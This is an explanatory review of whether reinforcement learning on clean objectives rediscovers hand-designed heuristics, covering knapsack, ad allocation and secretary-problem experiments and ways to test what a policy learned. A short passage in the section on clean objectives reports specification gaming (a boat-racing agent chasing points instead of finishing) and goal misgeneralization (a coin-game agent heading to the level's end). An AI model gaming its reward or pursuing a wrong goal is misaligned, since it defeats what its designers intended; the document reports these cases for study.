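# Does reinforcement learning on a clean objective rediscover known hand-designed heuristics?

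## What the question asks and how an answer could be checked

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a reward measures the outcome, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. Over the past decade, researchers have used it to train neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights, on combinatorial problems. The goal in a combinatorial problem is to find the best arrangement from a finite but usually huge set, such as the best order in which to visit delivery addresses or the best way to fill a container. People worked on such problems long before neural networks existed, and they devised simple rules that give good solutions quickly. A network that learns only from its own scores may end up following one of those rules, a variant of one, or a rule that nobody has named.

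### Problems, rules and policies

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The knapsack problem is to choose which items to pack into a bag of fixed capacity for the highest total value, when each item has a value and a size. With only 20 cities, there are already about 60 million billion possible round trips. Both problems are NP-hard, which means that no exact method can stay fast on every large case unless P equals NP (Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues, 2026, *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning*). Whether P equals NP is an open question in computer science.

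People use heuristics, which are rules that give good solutions quickly, with or without a proof of how good. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) describes two for the travelling salesman problem. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest city not yet visited. The convex-hull heuristic first joins the cities on the outer boundary, as a rubber band stretched around the map would, and then adds the rest to the route. For the knapsack problem, the classic rule, which goes back to George Dantzig in 1957, packs items in order of value per unit of size, highest first. It can fail badly when a small item keeps out a more valuable large one. Given capacity 10, an item of value 2 and size 1, and another of value 10 and size 10, it packs the small item, which leaves too little room for the large one, and finishes with a value of 2 instead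 of 10. The optimality gap, the shortfall against the best known solution, is 80 per cent. A modified version compares the packed bag with the first item that did not fit and keeps whichever is worth more. If every item fits in the bag on its own, this version always reaches at least half of the best possible value.

Researchers compare a hand-designed heuristic with a neural network by treating both as policies. In the standard set-up, which Berto, Hua and colleagues (2023) lay out for more than 20 problems in *RL4CO*, a state consists of the problem plus the part of the solution built so far. An action extends the solution, for instance by one city. A policy maps each state to the next action, or to a probability for each possible action. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, note that heuristics are mostly rules, which can be read as policies.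 Rediscovery then means that a trained policy comes to follow a known heuristic that nobody showed it or rewarded it for following.

### Learning from a score

The usual way to train a network is to show it correct answers. *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the practical reason for not doing so here, which is that optimal answers are unavailable for most combinatorial problems. Imitating solved examples is also a problem for studying rediscovery, because the network may pick up patterns from whatever method solved them.

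REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, needs only scores. A small knapsack problem can illustrate one step of it. The capacity is 10 and the items, written (value, size), are (10,6), (4,5) and (4,5). Starting with the big item leaves no room for anything else, so the total is 10. Starting with a small item leaves room only for the other small one, so the total is 8. Suppose the policy starts with the big item with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its single weight. At θ = 0, it is equally likely to start with the big item or a small one.

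1. Sample actions. Two attempts happen to produce one opening of each kind.
2. Score the results: 10 and 8. Take their average, 9, as the baseline, the score to beat.
3. Multiply each attempt's advantage (score minus baseline) by the slope of the log-probability of the action taken. For the big item this is +1 × (1 − p) = 0.5. For the small item it is −1 × (−p) = 0.5.
4. Add the two, multiply by a step size, here 0.4, and move the weight. θ becomes 0.4 and p rises from 0.50 to about 0.60.

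Both attempts push the policy in the same direction, one by encouraging a good opening and the other by discouraging a bad one. The calculation doesn't use value per size, so if the policy ends up packing by value per size, it does so because that earned more reward.

Real training differs mainly in scale. Kool and colleagues trained each of their travelling-salesman networks on about 128 million random problems. Their baseline was the tour that the best policy so far built when it always took its most likely action, so a sampled tour counted as good only if it was shorter than that one.

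### Clean objectives

An objective is clean when the reward measures exactly what people want and gives no hint about how to achieve it. Tour length is a clean objective for the travelling salesman problem, and winning is one for a board game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an objective that isn't clean, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People want the boat to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets, not directly for progress around the course, and the trained agent pursued points at the expense of the race. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for such behaviour, which satisfies the stated objective but not its purpose.

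With a clean objective, a misspecified reward can't explain unfamiliar behavior. If a network trained to minimize tour length builds tours in an unfamiliar way, the cause must be the problem, the network or the training.

Hints spoil the test in the opposite direction. If a programmer adds a small bonus for items with high value per size, and the resulting policy packs by value per size, it has only rediscovered the bonus. Some hints are much harder to spot. Kool and colleagues discuss a 2017 travelling-salesman system by Dai and colleagues, which inserts cities one at a time into a growing tour and receives a reward at each insertion. Dai and colleagues flipped the sign of that reward and discounted later rewards, so that they counted for less. According to Kool and colleagues, this combination encourages the network to insert the farthest cities first, which is a well-known, effective heuristic.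 On that account, the heuristic came partly from the way the rewards were calculated. Step-by-step rewards add up to a solution's true objective value only if late rewards count in full, and Davidovich and colleagues build their framework without discounting.

Even a perfectly clean objective does not determine how a policy behaves outside its training problems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects cases from several kinds of deep-learning system in which the specification was correct but the trained program competently pursued the wrong goal in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes one of these cases, from a video game. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level, which was nearly equivalent during training.

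### Five grades of evidence

"The network has learned the rule" can mean several things of very different strength. Cognitive psychologists ran into this when they compared computer models with people. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* takes from Zenon Pylyshyn's work of 1984 a distinction between weak equivalence, where two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strong equivalence, where they also use the same procedure built from the same basic operations. For trained policies a finer division is useful:

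1. Equal scores. The policy's solutions are on average as good as the heuristic's.
2. Equal decisions. In the same state the policy and the heuristic choose the same action. The share of decisions on which they do so is their action agreement.
3. The same functional form. The choice depends on the same quantity in the same way. A policy might accept an item whenever its value per size exceeds some threshold, with the threshold where theory puts it.
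4. The same internal computation. The network works out that quantity internally, and its decision depends on the result.
5. The same behaviour off-distribution. Policy and heuristic go on agreeing on problems of a size or kind that the training distribution, the random source of practice problems, did not contain.

A policy can pass one of these checks and fail a supposedly easier one, so the order is a rough guide. Off-distribution behaviour comes last because it matters most to anyone who wants to predict the network, and because a rule like "best value per size first" applies to a bag of any capacity. Kong, Liaw and colleagues (2019), in *A New Dog Learns Old Tricks*, similarly define an algorithm as something that works for inputs of all lengths. Failure on larger problems is harder to interpret than success, because a network may contain the right rule and still fail when its inputs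 are larger numbers than any in its training. Kong and colleagues guard against this in their knapsack experiments by giving the network fractions, such as the share of the bag already full, instead of absolute amounts.

Equal scores and equal decisions are weak evidence that two policies follow the same rule. For example, a knapsack of capacity 10 could be filled by taking the items with the best value per size first, or by a cruder rule that takes the smallest items first and uses value only to break ties between items of equal size.

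| Items (value, size) | Best value per size first | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|
| (6,5), (5,5), (7,8) | packs (6,5) and (5,5), scores 11 | packs (6,5) and (5,5), scores 11 |
| (10,6), (4,5), (4,5) | packs (10,6), scores 10 | packs (4,5) and (4,5), scores 8 |

The two rules make the same choices and get the same score on the upper bag, but they choose differently at the first move on the lower one. If every item in the practice problems has value 1, value per size is one divided by size, so both rules always put the items in the same order. Even a million such bags would show identical scores and 100 per cent action agreement. A graph of acceptance against value per size wouldn't distinguish the rules either, because a policy that uses only size would show the same sharp threshold. An observer has to vary value and size separately to tell the rules apart.

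High but imperfect agreement between a policy and a heuristic can mislead, because many decisions are easy or forced (the last city of a tour leaves no choice) and any two sensible policies will make them the same way. Shared mistakes are more informative. The psychologists' chapter lists errors among the evidence that goes beyond matching outputs, and the idea applies well here. If a policy loses the same two points on the lower bag as "smallest first" does, that is better evidence for that rule than a long run of successes that every good rule would share.

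More data of the same kind may not help either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at the moment of response. Trials that only set the input and read that output therefore cannot tell them apart, however many are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials. The paper also gives a minimum number of trials for establishing any claim about how a system computes. The minimum depends on D*, the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false, under the best choice of experiments within a given design. If D* is zero, no experiment of that design can establish the claim. If D* is positive, a test that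 is sure to confirm a true claim, with error probability at most α, needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For the two packing rules, watching choices on equal-value items gives a D* of zero, while the lower bag in the table separates them in one trial.

### Tools for looking past the score

A policy plot is the simplest tool. The researcher varies one input, holds the others fixed or averages over them, and plots the probability of each action. Kong and colleagues read learned rules off such plots. This works well when the policy takes only a few numbers as input, as in their basic knapsack set-up, where the state consists of four numbers. A network that receives the coordinates of 100 cities has far too many inputs to plot. A plot also shows only the quantities the researcher chose to draw.

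A probe is a simple model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a decision. If a linear formula can recover the distance between two cities from those numbers, the network holds that distance in an easily readable form. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, tested this on the network of Kool and colleagues. On problems with 20 cities, a linear probe explained none of the variation in distance at the input stage, where the network has only re-expressed the raw coordinates, and about 25 per cent after the main layers. A probe that could also multiply activations together explained 71 and 93 per cent. Most of the second probe's success comes from the probe itself, which can calculate much of the distance from the coordinates. Any probe shows only that information is present, and the network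 may never use it.

Causal interventions test whether a network uses the information that an explanation says it uses. The researcher changes an activation or an input and checks whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts. Work by He and colleagues applied this test to networks that track parity, which is whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. The network reads one string, the researcher overwrites a few of its units with the values they take after a different string, and the network continues. If its answers now fit the other string, those units carry the parity. A good intervention also needs a control. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) pushed a routing network's activations in a direction that a probe had identified, and compared the effect on the next choice with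 that of an equally large push in a random direction.

A surrogate is a readable model that someone fits to imitate a network's decisions. In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) build one from short programs, each stating a decision rule, and a small neural "router" that weights the programs in each state. They measure fidelity by action agreement, which is how often the surrogate's top choice matches the network's. They say that a surrogate "explains behavior rather than mechanism". Even close imitation shows only what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs. The paper uses "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose steps match the steps inside the network.

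Interventions also have a limit, because more than one explanation can pass the same causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true", and then enumerated the possible explanations. Two candidate algorithms passed the causal test perfectly, each at several places in the network. Exhaustive enumeration is feasible only for very small networks, so it is unclear how badly this problem affects larger ones. One response they discuss is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or let people control it.

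### Few good strategies, or many

There are two reasonable expectations about what training will find, and people hold both.

The first is that good strategies are few, so any process that keeps improving the score must eventually find them. Kong and colleagues make a version of this argument: a network of fixed size that does well on inputs of many lengths has to represent a succinct logic, which one can then compare with the pen-and-paper algorithm. They also choose training cases that narrow the range of strategies that score well. For some problems, theorists have found a distribution of cases on which no algorithm can beat a certain score, and a policy that scores well on it has probably learned part of the optimal method. The argument is strongest when the best rule is short and its rivals clearly score worse. It is weaker as a claim about networks in general. The networks Kong and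 colleagues use have from roughly 5,000 to about a million weights, and a network with a million weights can represent much that is not succinct.

The rival expectation is that many strategies earn about the same reward, so training may settle on one that people do not recognise. The design of the network or the details of the training may influence which one. In the equal-value knapsack, the two rules earn exactly the same reward. Duan and colleagues note that there are combinatorially many possible decision rules, with their adjustable settings, and that named heuristics cover only a few of them. In He and colleagues' study, all 30 trained parity networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the smallest set of units that reliably carried the parity had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

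That last result is weaker evidence for the second expectation than it first appears, because all 30 networks compute the same function and may well do so by the same steps, spread over different numbers of units. Strategies could have few functional forms but many internal computations, in which case both camps would be partly right. Repeated training helps to separate the two views. Independent runs that reach the same training score should make the same decisions on unfamiliar problems if there are few good strategies, and different decisions if there are many.

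## Ad allocation, the knapsack and the secretary problem: policies trained where the best rule is known

For a few combinatorial problems, theorists have proved which rule is best, so a trained policy can be compared with a known answer. Kong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning finds that rule for three of these problems. They concluded that the trained policies behave consistently with the best rules, but their tables support this much better for some versions of the problems than for others.

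All three problems are online, meaning the input arrives one piece at a time and each decision is final before the next piece appears. Theorists grade an online rule by its competitive ratio, which is the rule's score divided by the best score possible with the whole input known in advance, measured on the input where the rule does worst by this comparison. A rule with a competitive ratio of 1/2 always earns at least half of the best possible score.

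Kong and colleagues trained partly on what they called universal training sets, which are the theorists' worst-case distributions, where no rule can beat a certain score. A policy could still do well on one such distribution and badly everywhere else, so they also used high-entropy training sets, which mix many kinds of input so that a policy gains little from the quirks of any one kind. For each problem they trained an ordinary feedforward network with REINFORCE.

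### Ad allocation

A search engine sells advertising slots as queries come in. Each advertiser has a budget and bids on the slots that interest it. The engine gives each slot to one advertiser or leaves it empty, and the winning bid comes out of that advertiser's budget. The goal is to maximize total revenue.

Suppose advertisers A and B each have a budget of 100 and bid 1 for any slot they want. Both want the first 100 slots, but only B wants the next 100. A search engine with perfect foresight would earn 200. A greedy rule, which sells each slot to the highest bidder, earns only 100 if it breaks ties in B's favour, because it uses up B's budget on the first 100 slots. Balance, a rule that Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs published in 2000, gives each slot to the interested advertiser with the largest share of its budget left. It splits the first 100 slots evenly, sells another 50 to B and earns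 150. As budgets grow relative to bids, the competitive ratio of Balance tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63 (Vazirani, 2022), which is the most any rule can guarantee.

Balance takes no account of how much each advertiser bids, so it can do badly when bids differ. Mehta, Saberi and colleagues (2007), in *AdWords and generalized online matching*, extended it to that case. Their rule, which people call MSVV after the authors' initials, gives each slot to the advertiser with the highest discounted bid:

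discounted bid = bid × (1 − e^(x−1)), where x is the share of the budget already spent.

The discount factor is 0.63 for an untouched budget and 0 for an exhausted one. An advertiser who bids 1.0 and has spent 80 per cent of its budget has a discounted bid of 1.0 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) = 0.18. It loses to an advertiser who bids 0.5 and has spent 20 per cent, whose discounted bid is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.8)) = 0.28. If all bids are equal, MSVV makes the same choices as Balance. Mehta (2011), in *Online Matching and Adwords*, writes the same factor in terms of the unspent share. Kong and colleagues print a different factor, e^(1−x), where x is the spent share. It would give these two advertisers discounted bids of 1.22 and 1.11, so the first would win.

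The network received two numbers for each advertiser: its bid for the current slot and the share of its budget already spent. The reward for selling a slot was the bid, provided the advertiser could still pay.

For the version with equal bids, Kong and colleagues trained on two constructions from the theory. In the triangular one, the slots come in equal blocks. Every advertiser wants the first block, everyone except advertiser 1 wants the second, everyone except 1 and 2 wants the third, and only the last advertiser wants the last block. The optimal plan sells each block to the advertiser who is about to drop out, but if the advertisers are in random order, nobody can tell in advance who that is. The limit of 1 − 1/e comes from this construction.

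A greedy rule that breaks ties at random also does quite well on the triangular inputs. Kong and colleagues therefore added a construction called thick-z, which is bad for greedy rules. Each early slot interests one advertiser from the first half of the list and everyone in the second half, while each later slot interests only one advertiser from the second half. A rule that picks at random spends the second half's budgets on early slots and has almost no buyers left for the later ones. Its revenue falls to about half of what was possible, as Mehta explains. Training mixed both constructions, sometimes with the slots in random order.

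Kong and colleagues plotted the trained policy's chance of giving an advertiser a slot against the share of its budget that advertiser had spent, with every other advertiser having spent half. Balance would always give the advertiser the slot if it had spent less than half its budget, and never if it had spent more. They describe the trained policy as "some version of balancing" that did not reach the exact trade-offs. The network has separate inputs for each advertiser, so unlike Balance it could favour some over others, and their summary plot could hide this because it averages the curves of all the advertisers.

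The revenue comparison covers 10 advertisers. The policy was trained with budgets of 50, so the rows with budgets of 100 test it on longer inputs.

| Inputs | Budget | Balance | Trained policy | Share of Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, original order | 50 | 326.9 | 300.1 | 0.92 |
| Triangular, shuffled slots | 50 | 472.3 | 427.7 | 0.91 |
| Triangular, original order | 100 | 657.8 | 608.2 | 0.92 |
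| Triangular, shuffled slots | 100 | 962.2 | 770.8 | 0.80 |
| Thick-z, original order | 100 | 695.9 | 663.6 | 0.95 |
| Thick-z, shuffled slots | 100 | 867.5 | 832.1 | 0.96 |

The worst result in the table is on an easy set of inputs. On the shuffled triangular set with budgets of 100, Balance earned 962.2 of a possible 1,000. Mehta explains, for a related rule, that the triangular construction contains many nearly perfect allocations, so a random order of arrival leaves room to recover from early choices. A policy that balances only roughly should also do well there, so losing a fifth of the revenue suggests some other fault. The network may be offering slots to advertisers who don't want them or can't pay. Its inputs also give budgets only as shares, so they should be much the same for a budget of 100 as for a budget of 50. This makes the drop from 0.91 to 0.80 harder to explain by length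 alone.

A network with two inputs per advertiser cannot handle more advertisers than it was built for, so Kong and colleagues also trained a version that saw a coarse grid. Each cell held the share of advertisers within a certain range of bids and a certain range of spending. The policy chose a cell, and a random advertiser from that cell got the slot. This version trained on shuffled triangular inputs with 20 advertisers and 400 slots, where it earned 0.92 of what Balance did. On inputs of up to a million slots, it earned at least 0.84 of what Balance did. The shortfall hardly grew between 10,000 slots and a million, so whatever rule the network had learned carried over to inputs thousands of times longer, though it remained measurably worse than Balance.

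The grid version had weak spots as well. Its preference for advertisers with more money left disappeared when 90 per cent of the advertisers had spent exactly half. Kong and colleagues suspect that the network could not tell a small fraction from zero. On the largest shuffled thick-z inputs it earned 1,535.7 against 2,370.3 for Balance, a share of 0.65. (The size printed for those inputs, 50 advertisers with budgets of 100, cannot be right. Balance would then have earned less than half of the possible 5,000, which even a greedy rule avoids. The two totals can still be compared with each other.)

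For unequal bids, training used only the triangular construction. Each advertiser received a random weight between 0 and 1, which set its bid and scaled its budget. Kong and colleagues plotted the lowest bid with which an advertiser wins a slot at least half the time, when every rival bids 1 and has spent half its budget. The required bid rises with the share of its budget the advertiser has spent, as it should. Under MSVV it would start at 0.62 for an untouched budget and reach 1 when half the budget is spent. Beyond that point the rule requires a bid above 1, which never occurred in training, so the upper half of the curve is weak evidence of what the network learned.

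With 5 advertisers, random weights and 1,000 slots (ten times the longest training input), the policy earned revenue of 474.2 and MSVV earned 471.4. These inputs also came in shuffled order, which makes the triangular construction easy, and Kong and colleagues report no score for a greedy rule on them. The similar revenue is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned MSVV in particular. They leave it to future work to find training inputs that force a closer match.

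### The online knapsack

In the online knapsack problem, items arrive one at a time, and the policy must accept or reject each before seeing the next. The classical rule, which Kong and colleagues call bang-per-buck, is an online form of Dantzig's. It uses the first few items to estimate a threshold for value per unit of size, chosen so that all the items in the sequence above the threshold would just fill the bag. It then accepts every item that exceeds the threshold and still fits. The rule is nearly optimal when there are many items and each is small compared with the bag.

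The network's inputs were the item's value, its size, the fraction of the sequence that had passed and the fraction of the bag already full. Values and sizes were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If the policy accepts items whose value is at least r times their size, with r at least 1, an item of size s qualifies with probability 1 − rs when s is below 1/r. The average size accepted per arriving item is the integral of s(1 − rs) from 0 to 1/r, which is 1/(6r²). The ideal r makes this average equal B/n, so that n arriving items fill a bag of capacity B. The expected total value is then n/(3r).

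| Items and capacity | Ideal threshold r | Expected value | Bang-per-buck, measured | Trained policy | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, capacity 20 | 1.29 | 51.6 | 51.17 | 49.45 | 96.6% |
| 500 items, capacity 50 | 1.29 | 129.1 | 128.61 | 124.75 | 96.9% |
| 1,000 items, capacity 50 | 1.83 | 182.6 | 182.15 | 174.87 | 96.0% |

Kong and colleagues plotted the chance of accepting an item against its value per size and found a threshold in the right place for each set-up. The threshold was similar in the two set-ups where theory gives 1.29 and much higher in the third. This is better evidence than the scores that the policies learned the known rule, because the threshold changed between set-ups as theory predicts.

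The scores do exclude some cruder rules. In the first set-up, accepting every item below a fixed size would earn about 44.7 at best, and accepting every item above a fixed value would earn about 36. The policy earned 49.45, so it must use both value and size, though not necessarily their ratio. By the same kind of calculation, a rule that accepts an item when its value exceeds its size by at least 0.157 would also fill the bag and earn about 51.1, which is 99 per cent of the ideal and more than the trained policy earned. Its plot of acceptance against value per size would also look similar, climbing from about 12 per cent at a ratio of 1.2 to 78 per cent at 1.5. A plot over value and size separately would distinguish the two rules, because only the ratio rule has a boundary through the origin.

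A policy can also use the right threshold without having learned to calculate it. Kong and colleagues trained a separate policy for each set-up, and the right threshold never changed during training, so each policy can store the number in its weights. Bang-per-buck estimates the threshold from the items it receives, which is why it works on unfamiliar items.

The test used a mixture of two types of bag. Every item has value 1. In type X the items have size 1 or 4, and in type Y they have size 4 or 16, with equal probability. The best plan is to take only items of size 1 in X and only items of size 4 in Y. An item of size 4 is therefore a bad choice in X and a good one in Y, but it looks the same in both, so a policy has to remember earlier items to tell which type of bag it is filling.

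With the original four inputs, the policy reached 73 per cent of the optimum. It took items of size 1 and 4 in X, and only size 4 in Y, as a single fixed threshold would. The result is close to the expected 70 per cent. If small items are plentiful, buying both sizes in X fills the bag with items of average size 2.5 and collects 40 per cent of the best value, while the policy collects the full value in Y. Kong and colleagues then added a histogram to the inputs, showing the total size of the items seen so far at each level of value per size. The policy then reached 95 per cent and chose correctly in both types. The network could therefore learn to infer a threshold from a summary of past items, but the researchers had designed that summary and already sorted it by value per size.

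In *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Returns Management*, Linden, Paul and colleagues (2025) later treated assigning returned goods to shops as packing items into one or more knapsacks. They trained Kong and colleagues' policy on sequences of 200 items in which value and size were unrelated, weakly correlated or strongly correlated. They also trained their own policy, PostAlloc, which can put a few items aside and decide on them later. The table gives optimality gaps in per cent for a single knapsack. "Offline greedy" packs by value per size with the whole sequence known in advance.

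| Value and size | Take all that fits | Kong and colleagues' policy | PostAlloc | Offline greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 36.76 | 2.31 | 1.20 | 0.04 |
| Weakly correlated | 15.30 | 12.38 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Strongly correlated | 4.50 | 2.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The result holds up when values and sizes are unrelated, the case closest to the 2019 experiments. On weakly correlated items, the policy barely improved on taking everything, although packing by value per size was still almost perfect. The PostAlloc figure shows that a network of the same size could represent a good policy for correlated items. The trained PostAlloc policy never postponed anything on those items, so it used only acceptance and rejection, as Kong and colleagues' policy does, and its hidden layers were the same size. The difference was in the training, which for PostAlloc included a second network that learned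 a baseline for REINFORCE.

Linden and colleagues found that Kong and colleagues' policy had exactly the same gap as "take all" in three of the six correlated tests with several knapsacks. PostAlloc also reverted to "take all" with seven knapsacks. Training produced a known heuristic in these cases too, but the heuristic was a poor one.

### The secretary problem

In the secretary problem, n candidates arrive in random order. The employer must hire or reject each one immediately and wins only by hiring the best. The classical rule, wait-then-pick, rejects the first r candidates and then hires the first one who is better than everyone before.

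The best r follows from the chance of success. The best candidate is in position j with probability 1/n. If j is greater than r, the rule hires this candidate exactly when the best of the j − 1 earlier ones was among the r it rejected automatically. That has probability r/(j − 1). Adding up the positions from r + 1 to n gives

P(success) = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/(n−1)] ≈ (r/n) ln(n/r).

If x is r/n, this is −x ln x. Its slope, −ln x − 1, is zero at x = 1/e. The employer should pass over about the first 37 per cent of the candidates, and will succeed about 37 per cent of the time.

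Kong and colleagues trained policies on four versions of the secretary problem. In each version, the network's input included the current position in the sequence, and the versions differed in what other information it received. The reward was +1 for choosing the best candidate and −1 for any other outcome.

| What the network sees | Best known rule | Best rule's success at n = 100 | Trained policy's success at n = 100 |
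|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the candidate is the best so far | Wait-then-pick | 0.373 | 0.371 |
| The candidate's percentile among those so far | Wait-then-pick | 0.370 | 0.358 |
| The candidate's value, always uniform between 0 and 1 | Falling threshold | about 0.58 | 0.530 |
| The candidate's value and the highest value so far, from a range that changes each time | Wait-then-pick | 0.370 | 0.267 |

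In the simplest version of the secretary problem, the learned policy matches the known rule more closely than anywhere else in the study. The plot shows that it starts to accept candidates after about 1/e of the sequence, or 37 per cent. It had trained on sequences of up to 100 candidates, and on sequences of 2,000 it scored 0.372, the same as the classical rule. The plot is needed to identify the cut-off because the score depends very little on it. Waiting for 30 per cent of the candidates would succeed 36.1 per cent of the time, and waiting for 45 per cent would succeed 35.9 per cent of the time. The policy's score has a standard deviation of 0.015, which is too large to distinguish those cut-offs from 37 per cent.

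When values always come from the same range, a policy doesn't need to reject early candidates to learn what a good value is. A candidate with a value of 0.99 out of a possible 1 is probably the best, even if it comes first. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017) notes that the 1/e rule holds only when the distribution of values is unknown. When it is known, the best policy accepts any value above a threshold that falls as the end approaches. Kong and colleagues found a falling threshold in the trained policy too. The same training method produced a different rule when the best rule was different, which counts against the idea that the network or the algorithm is simply biased towards waiting. The trained policy scored below the best policy, with 0.584 against 0.609 for 10 candidates and 0.530 against about 0.58 for 100.

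In the last version, each sequence draws its values from a new random range, so the policy has to look before it can judge. The plot again shows a wait of about 1/e, which Kong and colleagues call somewhat surprising. The scores fall away as sequences get longer:

| Candidates | Wait-then-pick | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.393 | 0.404 |
| 20 | 0.376 | 0.366 |
| 50 | 0.371 | 0.331 |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.267 |

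A policy that waited for the right time and then hired the first new maximum would score about 0.37 at every length, so the learned policy must go wrong somewhere the plot does not show. The network may be misjudging whether a candidate's value exceeds the running maximum. Among 100 uniform values, the top two are on average only about 1 per cent of the range apart, so the network has to compare values that finely. In the simplest version, the researchers' program made this comparison and gave the network the result.

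Training on long sequences from the start would be very slow. An untrained policy that accepts or rejects at random gets past the first 37 candidates about once in 137 billion attempts, so it gains no experience of the stage at which hiring is worthwhile. Kong and colleagues began with 10 candidates and added 10 more whenever the policy did well. The network receives its position as a fraction of the sequence, so what it learns on short sequences carries over to long ones. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) analysed this method mathematically in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Policy Optimization for Online Combinatorial Optimization*. They proved that starting small exponentially reduces the mismatch between the situations a policy practises on and those the best policy would meet. One short stage can replace the many that Kong and colleagues used. The guarantees cover a related training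 method and policies that score actions by a weighted sum of fixed features, so they don't directly apply to the networks in the 2019 study.

### What the researchers supplied

The rewards in these experiments were clean and nobody showed the networks a classical rule, but knowledge of the problem still entered in other ways.

The training data drew on existing theory. Theorists devised the triangular and thick-z constructions to prove limits on what online rules can do, and Kong and colleagues added thick-z specifically to make greedy policies fail. Someone facing a problem without a known best rule would usually have no such constructions. Theorists had none for the online knapsack, and the policies trained on plain random items learned a fixed threshold but not the procedure that finds it. The constructions penalize bad rules, but the policy still has to find a better one because they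 don't contain the answer as a solved example would.

A more serious objection is that the network's inputs may give away part of the heuristic, though this applies more to some cases than others. An advertiser's spending is a basic fact that anyone devising Balance would also have had. The histogram in the two-type knapsack test is much closer to a hint about method. In the simplest secretary problem, the input includes whether the current candidate is the best so far. Any other candidate can never win, so the network only has to learn when to start accepting. Finding that single number by trial and error is a much smaller achievement than inventing wait-then-pick.

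Such inputs can matter a great deal. In the two-type test, the policy reached 95 per cent of the optimum with the histogram and 73 per cent without it. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, calling the running maximum in the secretary problem a "hint" and leaving its removal to future work. Their general framework trains two parts, one that updates a memory as the input arrives and one that makes decisions from that memory. In the experiments, they used their own program to update the memory and trained only the decision part by reward.

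The choice of problems also favours a positive answer, because Kong and colleagues selected problems whose best rules are short. They trace those rules to the primal-dual framework, which gives each scarce resource a price and accepts an offer if it is worth more than the resources it uses. The knapsack threshold is the price of a unit of space, and the MSVV discount reflects how the price of a budget rises as the budget is spent. They suggest that reinforcement learning might efficiently learn the rules for every online problem this framework can solve, but leave the question open. Success on these three problems gives little reason to expect the same where no short rule does well.

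The evidence consists of policy plots and scores. Kong and colleagues do not report how often the networks' actions match those of the classical rules. For the knapsack and the simplest secretary problem, the plots are evidence that the networks learned a rule of the same general form as the classical one. For ad allocation, they are evidence of a preference in the right direction. Kong and colleagues did not look for the relevant quantities inside the networks or intervene on them, so none of the three experiments tests whether a network computes its decision the way the classical rule does.

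### Learning the hard inputs as well

Mehta and Sivakumar, who both worked on the 2019 study, later joined Zuzic, Wang and colleagues in trying to do without hand-picked training data. In *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020), they aimed to design an ad-allocation algorithm "tabula rasa", with no human insight beyond the objective and the constraints. They trained two networks against each other. One allocates the slots, and the other, the adversary, generates inputs on which the current allocation does badly. As the allocating network improves, the adversary moves on to other inputs.

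A fixed set of hard inputs is also not enough. A greedy rule and MSVV score about the same on the triangular inputs, so training only on those inputs does not favour MSVV. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors. The toughest opponent plays each move a third of the time, and always playing rock does as well against it as any other strategy. Someone who practised only against that opponent could settle on rock and then lose every game to a player who always chose paper. An adversary that adapts would start playing paper as soon as the player began to favour rock.

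To check this, Zuzic and colleagues recreated the 2019 approach by training a network on fixed hard inputs, and it failed on easy random ones. This fits Kong and colleagues' own results, where the policy did worst relative to Balance on triangular inputs that shuffling had made easy. The failure also suggests that the policy's shortfall there came from the choice of training data as well as from imprecise learning.

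Training used 25 slots and 5 advertisers, and the largest tests used 400 slots and 20 advertisers. Kong and colleagues had used a million slots to test for a rule that holds at any length. These small experiments show that a network can learn without a theorist's worst-case inputs at this scale, but they leave open whether the method would work at a million slots.

Whether this counts as reinforcement learning depends on how strictly one uses the term. The objective is just as clean, and nobody provides correct answers. But Zuzic and colleagues made the whole score a smooth function of the network's outputs, so they could calculate directly how a small change in each allocation would change the score. REINFORCE uses only the scores of the attempts it samples. The 2020 study therefore answers the complaint about training data as it applies to learning from a clean objective in general, but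 these experiments don't show that trial and error alone would get as far with a learned adversary.

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2021) uses the same two-network design on a problem in which the algorithm both allocates resources and sets prices. The learned algorithm outperformed the best existing online algorithms under various settings, so it cannot simply have been following them. Training on learned hard inputs may therefore lead a network to depart from known rules as well as to rediscover them.

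## Vertex cover and maximum cut: policies that build a solution one node at a time

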